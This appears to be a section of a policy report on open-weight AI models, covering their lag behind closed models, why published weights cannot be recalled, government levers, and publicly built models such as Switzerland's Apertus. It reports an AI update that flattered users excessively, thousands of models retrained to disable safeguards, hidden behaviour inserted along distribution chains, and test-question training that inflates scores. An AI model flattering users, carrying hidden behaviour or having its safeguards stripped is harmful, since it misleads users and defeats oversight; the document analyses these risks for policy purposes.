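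But open models are popular outside OpenRouter too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI had handled through its service for software developers at the end of March.

Chinese models account for a large share of use, but this does not give Chinese companies the same share of control. An American business can run a Chinese model in Virginia without sending the developer any money or data. The business still depends on the developer for the next version, unless it switches to another model.

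Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

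Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag for open models in hacking than in general ability. A forum post, *how far behind are open models* (2026), compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily look up.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model | 177 days |
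| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The post suggests that some developers of open models train on public test questions, or on very similar ones, which makes their models look better than they are. It also suggests that the longer estimate may be too high, because testers often run Chinese models through other companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured copy may score too low. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model might therefore reach open models in three months or in ten.

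### Why nobody can recall a published model

Taking a model off a download site does not delete existing copies, and the developer has no list of them. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Many of these are probably automated repeat downloads, so the number of people who have a copy is also unknown.

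OpenAI had much more control over a faulty version of GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered users excessively and, outside testers found, encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version, and nobody could keep using the faulty one.

Modified copies are harder to trace than exact ones. People compress a model to fit a smaller computer, merge it with another or train it further, and each change produces a different file. A website that blocked only exact copies of the original would let these files through. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards. They add that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removing them more difficult.

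A law ordering everyone to delete a model would not reliably eliminate it even if nearly everyone obeyed, because one surviving copy is enough to make more. If 10,000 holders each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of complying, about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about one in 22,000.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Deleting the model would not take it away from attackers who had already downloaded it, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can protect people by delivering fixes sooner after it publishes them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends this kind of response in the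 wider software world when a model turns out to be too dangerous after release.

### What companies and governments can still limit

Hosting is the easiest thing to limit. Most people who use a large open model reach it through a company that runs it for them, so if the main hosts dropped it, most casual use would end. Determined users would have to find their own computers to run it on.

The hardware needed to run the largest models is an obstacle to their spread. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, has 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 powerful gaming cards. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips for a banned model, although they would need to know what a customer was running. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models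 within a year. Control over large computers therefore delays the spread of a given ability, perhaps by about a year.

A government can also discourage companies from using a model. The United States has considered several measures against Chinese models:

- In June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a panel of officials approved putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.
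- By October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, saw a turn towards limits on government purchases and support for American open models. Anthropic had meanwhile made it harder to copy Claude's abilities through distillation.
- In November, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported a plan to make American companies say publicly when they use Chinese models.

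These measures could reduce sales and slow the next release. None of them would remove a copy from somebody's computer.

The most effective time to act is before release. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who removes the safeguards has less to recover. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. However, filtering did not work when researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and it may not suit hacking, where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

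A developer can also offer a model through its own service for a few months and publish the weights later. The order matters because the developer can't take back weights it has published. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 100 points, and a dangerous model would do 3,000 points of damage. If the chance of danger is 5 percent, publishing at once is worth 100 − 150 = −50. Suppose also that waiting reduces the benefit to 80 points but gives testers time to catch four out of five dangerous models. The developer then publishes in 96 percent of cases, including the 1 percent in which testers miss a dangerous model, so waiting is worth 76.8 − 30, or about 47. If the other numbers stay the same, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.9 percent.

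American policy has so far concentrated on closed models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary pre-release tests would at first exclude American open-weight models. Officials may have reasoned that open models are less capable, and Xinhua also reported that these models could face review after a breakthrough. But a mistake about an open model is much harder to correct, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones.

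### Protection from a few controllers, or a common off switch

A hosted model can be recalled only if its owner is willing to stop it. If the owner is reckless or is using the model to gain power, outsiders may be better off with their own copies. No owner can cut everyone off from an open-weight model, but one reckless holder can cause harm.

The number of holders therefore affects some dangers far more than others. If each holder had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting something terrible, the chance of an attempt among five companies would be about 1 in 2,000. Among 100,000 holders, we would expect about ten attempts. This is a strong argument against publishing a model that could guide one person through making a biological weapon, because having the same model would not protect the victims.

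The argument against open weights is weaker where the danger comes from one group having much more capable AI than everybody else. Open weights would give more people a chance to detect the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. For hacking, the argument's strength is somewhere in between, since GLM-5.3 can help software companies find security holes as well as help attackers use them.

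However, open weights protect people less than the word "open" suggests. Conspirators could use a private model several months ahead of the open ones, and they might have a million chips to run copies of it. A university with an older model and a few hundred chips would be badly outmatched. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't make it easy to trust. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass between many people, any of whom could insert hidden behaviour, and that this makes it harder to establish who is responsible for harm.

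The effect of publishing a model also depends on what is already public. If an equally capable model is available, another one adds little danger and gives users more choice. Publishing the first open model with a new and dangerous capability is much riskier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sensibly supports full release only if the risk is acceptable even for versions that other people have stripped of their safeguards.

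### Publicly built models and the Swiss example

Public AI means models or computing power that are publicly funded, accountable to the public and open to public use. Its simplest form is a shared computer for researchers. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a machine at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. It is the largest part of the country's AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. Universities can use that time to test models and study neglected problems without asking a cloud company for free use of its chips, but the programme does not give the public a frontier model.

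Some groups also treat the data as a commons that its contributors own and govern together. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Under its licence, the recordings stay with the communities that gave them, so a company cannot simply take them for its own product.

Switzerland has built a complete public model. Researchers at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the data was not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They left out text from websites whose owners had refused to let AI companies collect it, even when an older collection already contained that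 text. They also published the training code and the means to reproduce the data, so outsiders can check how they made the model.

Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the supercomputing centre's machine in Lugano, with up to 4,096 chips running at once. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $12 million. The training used 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ at which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply.

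Before its final training as a chatbot, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 percent on a set of language tests, close to the 67.3 percent scored by Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. But Llama 3.1 was already more than a year old when Apertus launched. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American ones at launch. The original model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size at programming, mathematics and reasoning.

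Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also work with images and audio, and it reasons better than its predecessor. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found it improved but still had not used it for clients, because its answers did not follow their sources closely enough. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

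It is used mostly where openness, privacy or languages matter most. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive official documents with it, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Singapore's national AI programme adapted it to Southeast Asian languages. Swissinfo reports that the model has been downloaded more than four million times, but that the project's community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments. The real number of deployments could be much higher because the model is open.

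Publishing the weights did not by itself make Apertus accessible to ordinary people. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* acknowledged at the launch that practical use would require servers and other components. Public AI offers the new version as a chatbot (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), and the Swiss company Proton added it to its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) says this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use, which commercial developers get constantly.

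These projects operate at a far smaller scale than a frontier developer. Each GH200 contains a chip comparable to an H100, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents, roughly | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus training, at most | 4,096 | 0.24% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.31% |
| Alps, the whole machine | 10,752 | 0.62% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,740,000 | 100% |

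OpenAI could have done the calculations for Apertus in under three hours if it had used all its chips for the job and run them at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Its reported cloud bill for 2025, $16.3 billion, equals the price of about one Isambard-AI a week. Britain promised in 2025 to expand its research computing resource twentyfold by 2030, but 20 machines like Isambard-AI would have only about 6 percent of the computing power that OpenAI was using in 2025.

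Public institutions can therefore provide a dependable model for translation, research and government offices, but on these budgets they cannot replace the companies that decide which abilities appear next.

### Can the public decide how a model behaves?

Public funding does not determine whose values a model follows. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region, how an AI system should behave. The participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

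The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

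The experiment showed that ordinary people's preferences can shape a working model without making it worse, but it gave those people no lasting authority. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company chose which principle to adopt and could have adopted none. OpenAI also kept the final decision when, in 2025, it compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules.

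The Apertus team worked in the opposite direction, writing a charter before asking people about it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues based its 11 articles on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus, then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88 percent of whom passed an attention check. On average, 97.3 percent of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. Including people who were neutral or unsure lowers the figure to about 91 percent.

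Such high agreement is not very surprising, because few people object to accuracy or courtesy. Disagreement tends to appear when principles conflict, for example when respecting a user's choice would allow harm. The team also asked people to rank the articles, which gives a developer more guidance than a list that almost everyone approves. Participants put knowledge and sound reasoning first, and gave less importance to collective decisions and the long term.

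One article of the Apertus charter says that AI must leave ultimate control with humans and must not develop any form of self-preservation. Among people with an opinion, 96.7 percent agreed. But because Apertus is open, anyone can retrain a copy to ignore the charter, so the public's wishes apply only to versions whose operators choose to respect them.

To train Apertus on controversial questions, the team had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score possible answers by how well they followed the charter. They tested this judge on answers they had deliberately made worse, but a Chinese company's model still helped to interpret Swiss values. Without open-weight models, a small public project would have had to build its own judge or pay a closed developer for one.

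### Cost, state misuse and the meaning of "the public"

A country that wanted its own frontier model would pay far more than Switzerland has. If the computing for one model cost $4 billion, that would be about $440 per person in Switzerland, or about $9 per person if the whole European Union shared it. The country would have to pay again for the next model within a year or so. Adapting a model that a company has already published would be much cheaper. But the adapted model would lack the open training data that made Apertus attractive to Singapore's researchers, and there would be no new models to adapt if companies stopped publishing them.

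Even a modest public model takes resources from other work. Swissinfo reports that Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power for AI, and that this allocation is debated. One of Apertus's developers said in an interview with the IT company ti8m that the team planned two new versions a year, so the demand will continue.

A government that pays for a model might also use it for propaganda or surveillance. Openness helps outsiders detect bias and sometimes correct it. After DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer them and published the result in February 2025. But a government can likewise retrain an open model to remove the developer's limits on using it for surveillance. Leaving the decisions to universities, as Switzerland largely does, gives ministers less direct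 control over the model, but a future government could still change the terms of the funding.

It is also unclear which public should decide. Anthropic asked only Americans, although people use Claude in many countries. The Swiss team recruited participants through an online survey company and a university laboratory, so they may not be typical even of Switzerland. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, and most of the people who speak them had no say in the charter. Letting each community adapt its own copy avoids the need for one worldwide answer, but it also allows a community to choose rules that harm people outside it.

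A public institution does not have to publish its model's weights. It could let everyone use the model through a public service, admit independent inspectors and keep the ability to withdraw the model, but people would not have local copies that nobody can take away. Giving up those copies is probably not worthwhile for a model as capable as Apertus, because the weights of more capable models are already public. It might be worthwhile for a publicly built model at the frontier, but citizens would then have to rely on their government to use the off switch well.
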